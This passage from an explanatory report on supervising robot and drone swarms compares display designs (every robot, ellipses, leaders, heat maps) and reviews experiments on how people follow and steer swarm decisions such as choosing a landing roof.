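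Participants were looking across the floor, which made the formation's shape hard to make out, and the robots also took time to form it. The shape would probably be easy to recognise from above. Most participants named coverage as the hardest objective, although they made more mistakes with formation.

Gathering has also done well in research with a view from above, which is closer to what a remote supervisor would have. In *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion*, Kim and Follmer (2021) used online tests to compare several ways of showing where a group was headed. Movement based on collective behaviour was the most legible overall, and Capelli and colleagues report that the best version was rendezvous, in which the robots gather. When people had only a glance, however, adjusting the robots' trajectories worked better. A supervisor who often looks away to other work may therefore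 need a different kind of movement from one who watches continuously.

People don't necessarily trust a swarm more when its movement seems predictable. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025), people used a robot cloakroom whose swarm moved either in a grid or more organically. The style of movement affected how predictable they found the swarm, but their trust depended mainly on its performance and reliability. The experiment had 20 trials and measured how predictable the swarm seemed to people, which may differ from how well they could predict what it would do.

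### Signalling a fault by moving

A swarm could also use movement as a code, with some of its robots breaking off to perform a signal. Boucher, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Motion-based communication for robotic swarms in exploration missions*, designed nine such signals for six messages. They showed animations of them to 98 people online, who rated how well each message fitted each animation. Five of the animations were meant to report a fault or ask for help:

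| Intended message | What the robots did | What viewers ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | All met at one spot, then burst apart erratically | Intervention needed |
| Intervention needed | A few darted around while the others trembled in place | Intervention needed and low battery, about equally |
| Low battery | Dropped one by one from a diagonal line | No clear winner among low battery, no problem and end of communication |
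| Low battery | Moved in a wave that shrank to a still line | Start of communication, with low battery last |
| Broken communication | Pulsed in a line until one dropped out and half the line stopped | No clear winner among low battery, intervention needed and broken communication |

Viewers could see that a swarm needed help more easily than they could see why. Some of the confusion is harmless, because a supervisor who mistakes a low battery for another fault would still know to intervene, but mistaking it for "no problem" could mean losing the swarm. Boucher and colleagues suggest that one general call for help might work better than separate signals for each fault. Their viewers had no training, though, and a supervisor could learn nine signals in an afternoon.

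Feelings were harder to convey than requests. St-Onge and colleagues asked three choreographers to express six emotions with six small robots, then showed the results to 41 people. Fear was the most successful, but only 36 per cent of viewers rated it the best match for the movements meant to express it, while 33 per cent chose surprise.

These signals also depend on the robots detecting the fault first, a limitation that training would not remove. In Boucher and colleagues' system, the lead robot shares a status with the others, and a group of spare robots must agree on that status before signaling it. A severe enough communication failure could stop them from agreeing to report it.

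### What watching cannot reveal

Some of what a supervisor needs to know has no visible effect until it is too late to act. In the flood search, a drone flying toward a roof may already support that roof or may be going to inspect it for the first time. The supervisor can't learn how many drones support a roof by counting those flying around it, so researchers have built separate displays of support.

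Broken links are also invisible at first. When A, B and C are in a line with B in the middle, A first turns from 0 to 15 degrees, and it makes exactly the same turn if C has lost contact with A and B. The difference appears in how B and C move, but only after the lost link has begun to change the group's course.

Two different programs can also produce nearly the same movement. Capelli and colleagues dropped a version of coverage in which the important area moves over time from their recognition task because it looked too much like consensus in early tests. In both behaviors, the robots drew together and then travelled to the goal, but they were following different rules and might have responded differently to a new command.

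A plan that depends on a threshold may not show in the swarm's movement. If 60 drones must back a roof before the swarm chooses it, a swarm with 59 backers goes on searching much as before. A supervisor who relies on movement learns of the choice only after the sixtieth drone has joined and the drones have begun to leave.

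## Should the display show every robot or a summary of the swarm?

A computer can work out part of a swarm's state and draw the result, such as an outline around the swarm with a cross at its centre, so that the supervisor has less to judge by eye. A summary display like this can need far less data. In two experiments, people judged where a swarm was and where it would end up about as well from an outline as from 256 moving robots. They had more trouble judging its heading, and an outline can hide states that would be obvious from the robots themselves.

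### What each display draws and what it costs to send

Walker built four displays of the same simulated swarm of 256 robots. One of them, the individual display, showed every robot's position and heading. Each robot had to send two coordinates and a heading, so one update took 768 values, and the screen updated 60 times a second.

The summary display consists of two ellipses and a cross. A red ellipse encloses the whole swarm, and a smaller yellow one encloses the middle half of the robots. If the yellow ellipse is off to one side, the swarm is denser there. To find the outer ellipse, the robots run an algorithm among themselves that picks up to eight robots whose positions roughly define the smallest ellipse around the group. With eight points for each ellipse and one for the cross, the display needs 17 points, or 34 values. Five numbers describe an ellipse completely (two for its centre,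 two for its length and width, one for its tilt), so the display would need only 12 values if the robots also calculated the ellipses from those points.

The cross is easy to misread because Walker put it halfway between the outermost robots in each direction, not at the swarm's average position. Suppose 255 robots form a cluster 10 metres wide and another has strayed to a point 100 metres from the cluster's far edge. The cross would be 50 metres from that edge, on empty ground, while the average position would be about 5 metres from the same edge, inside the cluster.

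Walker's two leader displays show a few robots and hide the rest. One shows the edge leaders, the same robots (at most eight) that define the outer ellipse. The robots send at most 16 values for their coordinates, or 24 if they also send headings.

The other shows leaders spread through the group. The robots choose these leaders using timers. Each robot counts down from about ten seconds and restarts the count whenever it hears that a neighbour is a leader. If the count runs out, the robot becomes a leader. Most robots therefore have a leader within one radio link. One leader is enough if every robot can hear it, but a swarm strung out in a chain could have as many as 128.

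A heat map colours each patch of ground by how many robots are there. The amount of data it requires depends on the number of patches, not the number of robots. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) used maps of 40 by 40 cells, which the drones pass to one another and to the operator. Sending all 1,600 cells takes more data than sending the position and heading of 256 robots, and the map takes less data only above 533 robots. A grid of 10 by 10 cells would need just 100 values but would be much coarser.

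A convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the robots. It fits more closely than an ellipse, but it also covers any gaps inside the group. Designers sometimes add an arrow to show the direction of travel. A glyph reduces the swarm to one icon whose parts stand for different measures. Roundtree and colleagues describe one that showed the group's power level, task type and number of robots, with more detail in pop-up windows.

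| Display | Values per update for 256 robots | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 768 | Any measure of the group, which the viewer has to estimate |
| Centre and two ellipses | 34 | Headings, and gaps inside the outline |
| Edge leaders | Up to 16 | Everything inside the edge |
| Spread leaders | 2 to 256 | The exact edge |
| Heat map, 40 by 40 cells | 1,600 | Headings, and which robot is which |
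| Convex hull | 6 to 512, at two per corner | Density and gaps, and heading if there is no arrow |
| Glyph with three measures | 3, or 5 with a position | Shape and spread |

The savings matter most on a slow link. At 16 bits per value, a link that carries 10,000 bits a second could refresh the individual display every 1.2 seconds, or the two ellipses and cross 18 times a second. But the robots have to exchange messages to calculate a summary, so a summary helps only if they can communicate with one another more easily than with the supervisor.

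An earlier experiment that Walker describes made that assumption. People searching for targets with a swarm of 40 robots found as many when the display showed the swarm's average position and an ellipse as when it showed every robot in real time. They did significantly worse when the robots' links to one another were poor and the screen could also update only one robot a second, which meant that updating the whole swarm took 40 seconds.

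### Forecasting where the swarm will be

*The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) compared Walker's four displays. In the experiment, 26 people drew the area they expected a swarm to cover at the end of a 30-second trial. Each person saw every combination of display and behaviour (rendezvous, flocking and dispersion) twice, and could redraw the forecast as often as they liked.

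The researchers scored each drawing by its overlap with the true outcome:

overlap = area inside both shapes ÷ area inside either shape

Both shapes were convex hulls, one around the drawing and one around the robots' final positions. The score is 100 per cent for a perfect forecast and 0 if the shapes don't overlap. The measure is strict, so a square of the right size drawn a third of its width too far to the left scores only 50 per cent, as does a drawing in the right place with half the right area.

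Forecasts scored an average of 50.5 per cent when the display showed every robot and 51.2 per cent when it showed the centre and ellipses, a difference that was not significant. Both displays did significantly better than the edge leaders, at 45.5 per cent, and the spread leaders, at 46.9 per cent. The display could therefore send 34 values instead of 768 without measurably worsening people's forecasts, but forecasts were worse when people had to imagine the swarm from a few of its robots.

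The swarm's behaviour affected forecast scores much more than the display did. Forecasts averaged 65.8 per cent for dispersion, 43.1 for rendezvous and 40.0 for flocking. Walker suggests that dispersion scored well partly because the swarm ended up covering a large area, so a slightly imprecise outline lowered the score only a little. For dispersion, the spread leaders did about as well as the individual and summary displays, at 65.3 per cent, while the edge leaders scored lower, at 62.8.

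A forecast is most useful early, while the supervisor still has time to act on it. In the first 15 seconds of each trial, the four displays did not differ significantly overall. Within single behaviours, the centre and ellipses beat the spread leaders for rendezvous (37.5 per cent against 31.7), and the individual display beat both leader displays for dispersion by about five points. These differences are less certain than they look, because Walker's tests seem to treat about 1,650 drawings from only 26 people as independent.

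The task also suited the ellipse, because people had to draw an outline and an ellipse is one. Walker acknowledges that the result might have been different if they had been asked whether the robots agreed on a direction. Missing a split in the swarm could not lower anyone's score, because a convex hull around two separate groups includes the empty ground between them.

### Steering the swarm

Walker next had 21 people steer a flock of 256 robots to a goal 80 metres away, past 20 randomly placed obstacles. Participants could set a new heading or switch the flock to a compact mode, which slowed it but made it less likely to break up. The simulation paused three times in each trial so that they could draw the swarm's outline and its average heading. Everyone used each display three times.

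| Display | Time to reach the goal | Estimates of the outline | Estimates of the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | No significant difference from the next two | Equal best | Best |
| Centre and ellipses | As above | Equal best | In between |
| Spread leaders | As above | Worse | In between |
| Edge leaders | Slowest | Worse | Worst |

The ellipses don't show headings, so people had to work out the swarm's direction from the movement of the outline and cross. They did this about as well as people watching the spread leaders. People judged direction more accurately with the individual display than with either of these, which is an advantage if the supervisor has to report or correct the swarm's heading.

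This extra accuracy did not get the swarm to its goal any sooner. Across all the trials, better estimates of outline and heading were very weakly associated with faster journeys, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in time. The random obstacles must have caused some of the remaining variation. Even so, someone steering a flock can apparently do well with a rough idea of its heading, since they can watch how it responds and correct its course.

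The reason the spread leaders did so much better than the edge leaders is less clear. Walker's explanation is that robots throughout the group give a sense of its shape and density, while robots on the edge show only its limits. But the spread leaders also received the supervisor's commands under every display, so people who could see them were watching the first robots to turn, while people who saw the edge leaders usually were not. An experiment that sent the commands to the edge leaders would help separate the two explanations.

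Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. In the control experiment, they ranked the individual display slightly ahead of the ellipses and put the spread leaders last, although they took about the same time to reach the goal with all three. Their preferences did not correlate with their performance on the journey or on the estimates. In the forecasting experiment, most preferred the individual display by a wide margin, even though they forecast just as accurately with the ellipses.

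### When people need to see the robots

The people steering Walker's flock knew its goal because they had given it the command. A supervisor returning from another job may have to work out the goal from the screen. *Analysis of Human-Swarm Visualizations* (2018) tested this with swarms that were either going to a place or avoiding one, with and without obstacles. The swarm's task was easier to identify from displays that drew individual robots than from abstract displays, which Roundtree and colleagues say included convex hulls and arrows.

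This doesn't contradict Walker's results, because the question was different. An outline shows where the swarm is, but it hides how individual robots bend their paths near something, which may be the main sign that the swarm is avoiding it. Roundtree and colleagues also found in their review that abstract displays did as well as or better than displays of individuals when people had to perceive the structure of an animal group. They concluded that researchers needed to compare displays on a common task. Their own comparison, for colonies choosing a site, favoured the summary.

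Divband Soorati and colleagues asked 100 people with a degree or equivalent qualification what they thought of two displays. Everyone watched a 35-second video of 50 drones as black dots, then a video that showed the drones' density as a heat map. They rated the heat map as more usable (36.8 against 31.9) and more acceptable (34.6 against 29.7). They also said which display they would prefer in various situations:

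| Situation | Preferred dots | Preferred heat map |
|---|---|---|
| A larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Little time | 28 | 72 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 |
| Plenty of time | 43 | 57 |
| Being transparent | 44 | 56 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The preferences for limited communication, plenty of time and transparency were not statistically significant. People who liked the heat map in general still wanted to see individual drones when looking for errors.

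The study is weak evidence that heat maps work better, though. Participants did not perform a task with either display, and they always saw the dots first. They were also guessing about situations they had not experienced, such as a larger swarm than the one in the video. Walker found that people do not always perform best with the display they prefer, so designers should treat these votes as ideas to test.

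*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what it takes to keep track of individuals. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 flocking drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. The study examined the effect of changing the number of drones from one clip to the next.

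Changing the number of drones by two from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. People did worse when a clip had eight more drones than the one before, and better when it had eight fewer, than when the number stayed the same. Reported workload, however, tended to be at least as high as usual for the clip's size after a small reduction, as if the effort of the larger swarm had carried over. This effect disappeared with large changes. When a display shows every robot, the supervisor's workload may therefore depend on more than the current number of robots.

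Hunt and colleagues did not test a summary display, but their task would have been almost impossible with Walker's ellipses, because an ellipse barely changes when a robot vanishes from the middle of the swarm. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a lost drone automatically, which would remove one reason for making a person watch all of them.

### What an average hides

Heading is the clearest example of how much a summary can lose. Suppose 100 of the 200 drones in the flood search are flying east and the other 100 west. When a computer adds their headings as arrows to measure alignment, the two groups cancel out and the score is 0. If the drones are pointing in random directions instead, the arrows nearly cancel out, and the score is typically about 0.06. A supervisor would hardly see the difference on a dial running from 0 to 1.

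Yet the two swarms need opposite responses. Drones with random headings may have only just started to flock, in which case the supervisor should probably leave them to settle. But two halves flying apart will soon be out of radio contact, and the longer the supervisor waits, the harder they will be to bring back together.

One remedy is to double every heading before adding the arrows. East stays at 0 degrees, and west goes from 180 to 360, which is the same direction as 0. The arrows for the two halves now point the same way and score 1, while random headings still score close to 0. But this works only for opposite directions. If the swarm splits into three equal groups with headings 120 degrees apart, the arrows cancel both before and after doubling.

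A more general remedy is to count the groups. A computer can start with any robot, mark every robot it can reach through a chain of radio links, and then start again with any robot still unmarked. The number of starts is the number of groups. This requires a list of which robots are linked, or an estimate based on their positions. The warning also comes late, because two halves that are separating count as one group until the last link between them breaks.

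| State of the swarm | Alignment | Alignment with doubled headings | Linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flying east | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves flying east and west, still in contact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same halves after losing contact | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three equal groups 120 degrees apart, out of contact | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Random headings, close together | Near 0 | Near 0 | 1 |
| Circling in a ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

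The first four states each have a different set of numbers, but the last two are still practically identical. A designer could add another measure to detect circling, and then another for the next ambiguous case. Eventually the supervisor would have to read a panel of dials to learn something that is obvious from a glance at the moving robots.

Measures of position have the same problem. A swarm's spread, meaning how far its robots typically are from their average position, would increase if two halves moved far apart, but it could increase just as much if the swarm dispersed over the whole area. On Walker's summary display, both cases might appear as a large ellipse with a cross in the middle. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) mentions alignment, grouping and coverage as useful summary measures, and this example suggests why a display should use them together.

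### Combining a summary with the robots

The display can start with a summary of the swarm and draw individual robots when the supervisor zooms in or selects an area. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest this arrangement, with the heat map as the main display and the individual drones as a diagnostic tool. Showing the ellipses, the cross and full details for 20 selected robots takes only 94 values, about an eighth of the number needed to show all 256 robots.

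Detail on demand has two weaknesses. The supervisor has to wait for the detail if the link is slow and, more seriously, has to know when to ask for it. A supervisor has no reason to zoom in when the swarm's outline looks normal, so the summary needs to include measures, such as the number of groups, that expose likely problems, and to alert the supervisor when one of those measures changes.

When a display shows every robot, even selecting one can be awkward. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, built a tablet display that draws all 20 robots of a simulated swarm and lets the user zoom in on any part. They chose not to let users tap individual robots, because the robots are often too close together for users to hit the right one. Instead, users swipe to push every robot within a set distance, or mark areas for the swarm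 to avoid.

Thirty-one people used this tablet to guide the swarm to a target past hazards that could disable robots. They brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98 per cent of the tasks, and more than half the robots reached it in nearly 67 per cent. In nearly 94 per cent, more than half the robots were still working at the end. A display that shows every robot can therefore work for a swarm of 20. But Wattearachchi and colleagues tested no other display, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people would have done better with a summary. Twenty robots are also much easier to draw legibly than 256.

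What a display summarises also matters. In a simulated search for a missing person, Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, kept the drones' flight paths on the map and added a heat map of where the person was likely to be. Ten people from Swedish police, rescue and search organisations tried the system with and without the heat map, and reported less mental workload and more trust with it. The heat map gave them new information and hid none of the drones, so this does not show that they would have liked a heat map of the drones themselves. The drones also followed a set search pattern, which made them closer to a planned fleet than to a swarm.

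A heat map of the swarm is most useful when the supervisor needs to know which areas the drones have covered. In one of the maps that Divband Soorati and colleagues designed, an area's value rises when drones visit it and fades afterwards, so the supervisor can see which areas need another look. An ellipse drawn around the same drones would make a street inside it look covered even if no drone had visited it for ten minutes. The supervisor can also use the map to direct the swarm, lowering an area's value to attract drones or raising it to keep them away.

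The centre and ellipses are the best-supported choice for following a swarm's position and steering it as one body, at least when data is scarce. Edge leaders offer little benefit, because they save only 18 values compared with the ellipses, and Walker's participants did worse with them at forecasting, steering and judging both outline and heading. Spread leaders are more promising for steering, especially if they are also the robots that receive the commands. The case for drawing every robot is strongest when the supervisor has to recognise what the swarm is doing, judge its heading precisely or look for something wrong.

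The supervisor of the flood search will need several of these displays during one flight. An outline, an arrow and a count of groups would be enough while the 200 drones cross the district. If the swarm splits and the count changes from one to two, the screen should show individual drones, starting with those on either side of the gap.

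## How can a supervisor follow a choice the swarm is making?

A display can show the supervisor of the flood search how many drones back each roof, which the supervisor cannot see by watching them fly. Showing how much time the supervisor has left to change the outcome is harder, because support for a roof does not build up at a steady rate.

### From searching to moving

In Roundtree and colleagues' task, each simulated drone is always in one of four states. An uncommitted drone either searches for sites or waits at the hub. A drone that favours a site flies back to reassess it from time to time, and tries to recruit others whenever it is at the hub. Once enough drones favour the same site, they begin to commit to it. Committed drones stop comparing sites and win over the drones they meet. Finally, executing drones move to the site and set up a new hub there.

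Support for a site can fall as well as rise, because a drone can also withdraw its support before it commits. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) describes the algorithm behind this task in full. A drone may abandon its site, and is more likely to do so if the site is poor. It may also become uncommitted again after meeting a supporter of a rival site, which Cody et al. call inhibition.

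Each drone detects a quorum from the last 15 messages it received at the hub, not from a count of all the drones backing a site. It treats a quorum as reached when all 15 messages came from drones in the same state that support the same site. The 30 per cent line on the supervisor's screen is therefore only an approximate guide to when the colony will commit.

### Why early counts mislead

Let x be the share of the swarm that backs a roof, and v the roof's value, where 1 is the best possible. A simplified version of the equations in Cody and colleagues gives the share one round later:

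next x = x + r × v × x × (1 − x) − (a ÷ v) × x

The middle term represents recruitment. A backer has to meet an uncommitted drone to recruit it, so recruitment is slow when there are few of either. The last term represents drones that stop backing the roof. The constants r and a set the rates of recruitment and abandonment, respectively.

Suppose that the roof has a value of 1, that r is 0.5 and a is 0.1, and that 4 of the 200 drones back it at the start:

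| Round | Drones backing the roof | Share of the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 5% |
| 5 | 20 | 10% |
| 7 | 36 | 18% |
| 8 | 47 | 23% |
| 9 | 60 | 30% |
| 10 | 75 | 38% |
| 12 | 107 | 53% |

After five rounds, 20 drones back the roof, a third of the 60 needed for a quorum. The other 40 join in only four more rounds. A supervisor would predict another 12 or 13 rounds from the average pace so far, or seven or eight from the latest round alone, in which about five drones joined.

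The roof gains its first ten recruits in about four rounds. Once it has 50 backers, the next ten join in less than one round. Support grows fastest at 40 per cent, between the 30 per cent at which the colony commits and the 50 per cent at which it moves. Growth then slows, and support levels off at 80 per cent, where as many drones leave as join.

### Why a nearby roof can beat a better one

Distance affects support because drones recruit only at the hub. Suppose a roof with a value of 0.7 is 150 metres from the hub and a perfect one is 350 metres away. At the simulation's speed of 60 kilometres an hour, a round trip takes 18 seconds to the near roof and 42 to the far one. If drones spend no time at the roof or the hub, each drone backing the near roof returns 3.3 times a minute, and each drone backing the far roof returns 1.4 times.

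Multiplying these rates by the roofs' values gives a recruiting strength of 2.3 for the near roof and 1.4 for the far one. The far roof would have the greater recruiting strength only if the near one's value were below about 0.43. Drones also tend to find the near roof sooner, so recruiting for it tends to start earlier.

Cody and colleagues made two changes to reduce this bias. Drones that return from a nearby site have to wait before recruiting, roughly as if they had flown further. Drones that favour a distant site try to recruit and inhibit others more often, in proportion to the site's distance. If the nearest site is 150 metres away, a drone that favours the roof at 350 metres makes 2.3 times as many attempts as one that favours the nearest site.

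In simulations without a supervisor, when the decision was easy because the best site was the nearest, the original algorithm chose that site 70 per cent of the time and the corrected one 77 per cent. In hard decisions, where the best site was the furthest away, the original chose it only 7 per cent of the time and the corrected one 64 per cent. The original often settled on a poor site nearby even after its drones had found the best one.

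The correction also slowed the colony. Easy decisions took 4.2 minutes on average instead of 2.2, and hard ones took 5.8 instead of 3.2. When 28 people supervised the colonies, they raised success in hard decisions to 56 per cent with the original algorithm and 81 per cent with the corrected one. Supervision therefore did not fully make up for the bias, so designers should show each site's value and distance next to its support.

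### Every drone or one icon per colony

Roundtree and colleagues used the corrected algorithm when they compared displays (*Swarm Intelligence*, 2021). One person supervised four colonies. Each colony had to choose the best site within 500 metres of its hub, move there, and then choose again. The best sites were close to the hubs in easy trials and further away in hard ones.

The supervisor could give three orders:

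- *Investigate* made ten uncommitted drones favour a site, and the supervisor could repeat it to add more.
- *Abandon* made the colony ignore a site until the supervisor cancelled the order.
- *Decide* made the colony choose a site at once, but was available only if at least 30 per cent of its drones already backed that site.

The individual display showed all 800 drones on a map. Uncommitted drones were yellow, those that favoured a site were green, and committed or executing ones were blue. Sites were also green, and higher-value sites were brighter. The supervisor could see drones streaming between a hub and a site, but had to open a window to find out exactly how many supported that site.

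The summary display replaced each colony with a rectangle with four parts, one for each state. Each part grew brighter as more drones entered its state. Each site was a square whose upper half showed the site's value in green and whose lower half showed, in blue, the support from whichever colony backed it most. A blue outline appeared around the site when support passed 30 per cent, and a green outline appeared when the colony began to move.

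This display had the same windows, and people relied on them heavily. For example, the blue half of a square did not show which colony was supporting the site, so a supervisor had to open a window whenever several colonies could reach it.

Twenty-eight people used each display and made 12 decisions each:

| | Individual display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 75% | 88% |
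| Best site chosen, easy decisions | 81% | 94% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Questions about the colonies answered correctly | 65% | 90% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The questions came roughly once a minute and covered all three levels of situation awareness. One of the hardest kinds required a prediction, such as whether support for a given site would fall. People answered 65 per cent of those correctly with the individual display and 90 per cent with the summary display.

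Simulated colonies without a supervisor chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time and took 4.8 minutes. People who could see every drone therefore shortened each decision by about half a minute but hardly improved the choice. Roundtree and colleagues report a significant improvement in accuracy even for this group. But their test compared single human decisions, each scored right or wrong, with averages over several simulated runs, so it is weak evidence for a gap of one percentage point.

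When the swarm chose a wrong site, it was often not much worse than the best one. Site values ranged from 67 to 100, and the chosen site averaged 90 with the individual display and 92 with the summary display, a difference that was not significant. If any dry, flat roof will do for the helicopter, the summary display's advantage is smaller than the success rates suggest.

### How far to trust the comparison

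The two groups took part in separate evaluations, at Oregon State University for the individual display and at Vanderbilt University for the summary. The screens and software also differed. Something other than the display could therefore explain part of the gap, though the groups scored similarly on a test of spatial reasoning.

Extra practice may have helped the summary group. The Vanderbilt results came from an evaluation that Cody and colleagues ran to compare algorithms. Half of those participants had already completed a 20-minute trial with the original algorithm on the same summary display before the trial used in the comparison. At Oregon State, everyone's first trial was the one used. Both groups also had practice sessions. The statistical tests treated all 672 decisions as independent, although they came from only 56 people.

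On average, 44 per cent of the sites that users of the summary display told colonies to abandon were the best available, compared with 32 per cent for the individual display. The difference was not significant, and some of these orders may have been sensible, since supervisors had to stop two colonies from moving to the same site. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people overlooked a site's value because the value filled only half of the square.

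Some people also repeated the order to abandon a site, although once was enough. For a few users of the summary display, repeats made up as much as a fifth or a quarter of their orders to abandon. This may have happened because a few drones sometimes failed to follow a hub when it moved. Drones received orders only at the hub, so these strays never got the order and could go on exploring the site. The window then still showed some support for the site, so the supervisor may have resent the order, thinking it had failed.

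This explanation is plausible, but Roundtree and colleagues did not test it. They propose showing zero support as soon as the supervisor gives the order. That would match what people expect, but it would hide that drones are missing. A better label might be "abandoned, 3 drones out of contact", which would confirm the order and explain the leftover support.

### Crossing two displays with two algorithms

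In a follow-up analysis, Roundtree and colleagues asked whether the best algorithm and the best display would also make the best combination. They compared the corrected algorithm with a baseline in which drones found and assessed sites but did not recruit one another. With the baseline, the supervisor had to build support for a site by repeating the order to investigate it, and then make the final choice.

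| | Individual display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| Drones recruit one another | 75% correct, 4.3 minutes | 88% correct, 4.0 minutes |
| Supervisor builds support | 75% correct, 5.7 minutes | 93% correct, 5.3 minutes |

With the summary display, people were fastest when the drones recruited one another and most accurate when the people built up support themselves. The individual display had the advantages that its users left fewer windows open, which kept the screen clearer, and gave fewer orders to abandon or decide. No combination was best on every measure, so a designer has to know whether speed or accuracy matters more.

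The summary display did better with both algorithms, but this is not a replication, because the same 56 people used both. They always used the baseline algorithm last, when they had the most practice, which may explain some of their accuracy with it. The algorithm still affected how well people could predict the future. Among users of the summary display, correct answers about the future fell from 90 to 77 per cent when the drones stopped recruiting one another.

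Roundtree and colleagues concluded that adding support for good sites worked better than ruling out others, but the evidence is weak. For example, in hard decisions with the summary display and the corrected algorithm, the correlation between orders to investigate and success was only 0.2. People may also have given more of these orders when decisions were already going well.

### Adding a progress bar

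Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (2024), redesigned the summary display so that people would need to open fewer windows. Each colony's icon now showed the number of the site with the most support. Next to it, a yellow bar grew as more drones favoured that site, and a dotted line marked the 50 per cent level at which they would begin to commit. An orange bar then showed how many had committed.

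They built two versions. The Simple version had these bars and a symbol that previewed whether an order would help, make no difference or do harm. The Informed version used arrows and shading to preview how far an order would move the bars. It also gave the number of the site the colony had rated highest, with a blue bar showing how likely the colony was to choose it. Both versions put a large red cross over abandoned sites.

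Twenty-five people took part, and each used both versions. The last column of this table comes from the earlier experiment at Vanderbilt:

| | Simple | Informed | Earlier summary display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 81% | 88% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Abandoned sites that were the best available | 7% | 13% | 44% |
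| Orders per decision | 4.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Questions answered correctly | 64% | 64% | 90% |

People using the new displays abandoned the best site much less often and almost never repeated the order. They also opened or closed a site's window 22 to 25 times across an easy and a hard trial, compared with 82 in the earlier experiment. But the bars, the previews and the red cross were all added at once, so it is impossible to say which was responsible.

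Comparisons with the earlier display are also difficult because the task changed. In the earlier experiment, sites disappeared as colonies took them, which made later decisions easier. In the new one, each colony always had at least four sites to choose from. The questions were also harder. For example, an earlier question was whether a colony was likely to choose a site, while a new one was which colony could reach the best site faster if the supervisor had it investigate a given site. Similar accuracy on a harder task is encouraging, but establishing an improvement would require testing all three displays on the same task.

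The comparison between the Simple and Informed versions is fairer, and it showed little clear benefit from the likelihood bar. The versions did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or questions answered correctly. In hard trials, people using the Informed version chose sites with a slightly higher average value (97 against 96), but they also abandoned the best site more often (14 per cent against 7). Both differences were significant. Bhagat Smith and colleagues suspect that the arrows were confusing and that the forecast may have been inaccurate.

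### What the bar has to estimate

The yellow bar counts current support and is accurate as long as the data are, while the blue bar is a forecast. A reliable forecast would have to account for how many drones back each site, the sites' values and distances, and how many drones are uncommitted or still in flight. It would also have to allow for chance, since the same starting point can lead to different choices.

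Bhagat Smith and colleagues used a much simpler rule based on current support. Suppose 30 drones back the best roof, 50 back a worse one and 20 back a third. If the supervisor orders the colony to abandon the worse roof, the rule divides that roof's 50 drones in proportion to the remaining support, adding 30 to the best roof and 20 to the third. Forecast support for the best roof therefore doubles to 60. In the simulation, however, those 50 drones first become uncommitted, and backers of the other roofs then have to recruit them. If the third roof is much closer to the hub, it may gain more than the 20 drones forecast.

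A designer could instead run the swarm's program many times and record how each run ended. Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues did this in *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms* (2024), using ten simulated agents and two sites, one twice as good as the other. The agents chose the better site in 348 of 500 trials. For each arrangement of the agents that came up, the researchers calculated the share of runs passing through it that ended well. A display that recognised the current arrangement could show that share as the likelihood of a good choice.

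Forecasting a large swarm's choice is difficult because its agents can be arranged in so many ways. In Jain and colleagues' model, an agent choosing between two sites can be in any of 11 conditions, such as recruiting for the first site or travelling to the second. Ten interchangeable agents can be arranged in about 185,000 ways, and 200 agents in about 37 quadrillion. Jain and colleagues trained a neural network to place similar arrangements close together, so that a forecast would not need an exact match. Arrangements that led to good choices tended to form separate clusters from those that led to bad ones, but there was some overlap. They tested only groups of 5 and 10 agents, and did not measure how accurate the forecasts would be.

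Their simulations also suggest why a count alone is not enough to estimate the time left. Choices took longer when the sites were further away. When the two sites differed in value by 0.2, choices took longer if both sites were poorer, but when the difference was 0.5, choices were quick either way. The researchers left runs that never reached a quorum out of the average times, so an estimate based on those averages would imply that every choice ends.

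### When support stalls or reverses

A bar for the leading site can be nearly full even though that site is about to lose. For example, we can add a second roof to the recruitment equation, keeping r at 0.5 and a at 0.1, and let each roof's backers make the other's backers abandon their choice. Roof A has a value of 0.7 and starts with 30 backers. Roof B has a value of 1 but starts with 10 because the drones found it later.

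| Round | Backers of roof A | Backers of roof B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 18 |
| 5 | 44 | 25 |
| 7 | 45 | 33 |
| 9 | 44 | 42 |
| 10 | 42 | 46 |
| 13 | 33 | 63 |

In round 7, roof A has 45 of the 60 backers it needs for a quorum, so a bar for the leading roof would be three-quarters full. Roof A never gets any closer, and roof B overtakes it in round 10 and reaches the quorum in round 13. When B takes the lead, a single bar would barely move, and only the roof number beside it would change. A supervisor who could see both roofs' recent gains would notice by round 5 that B was growing faster.

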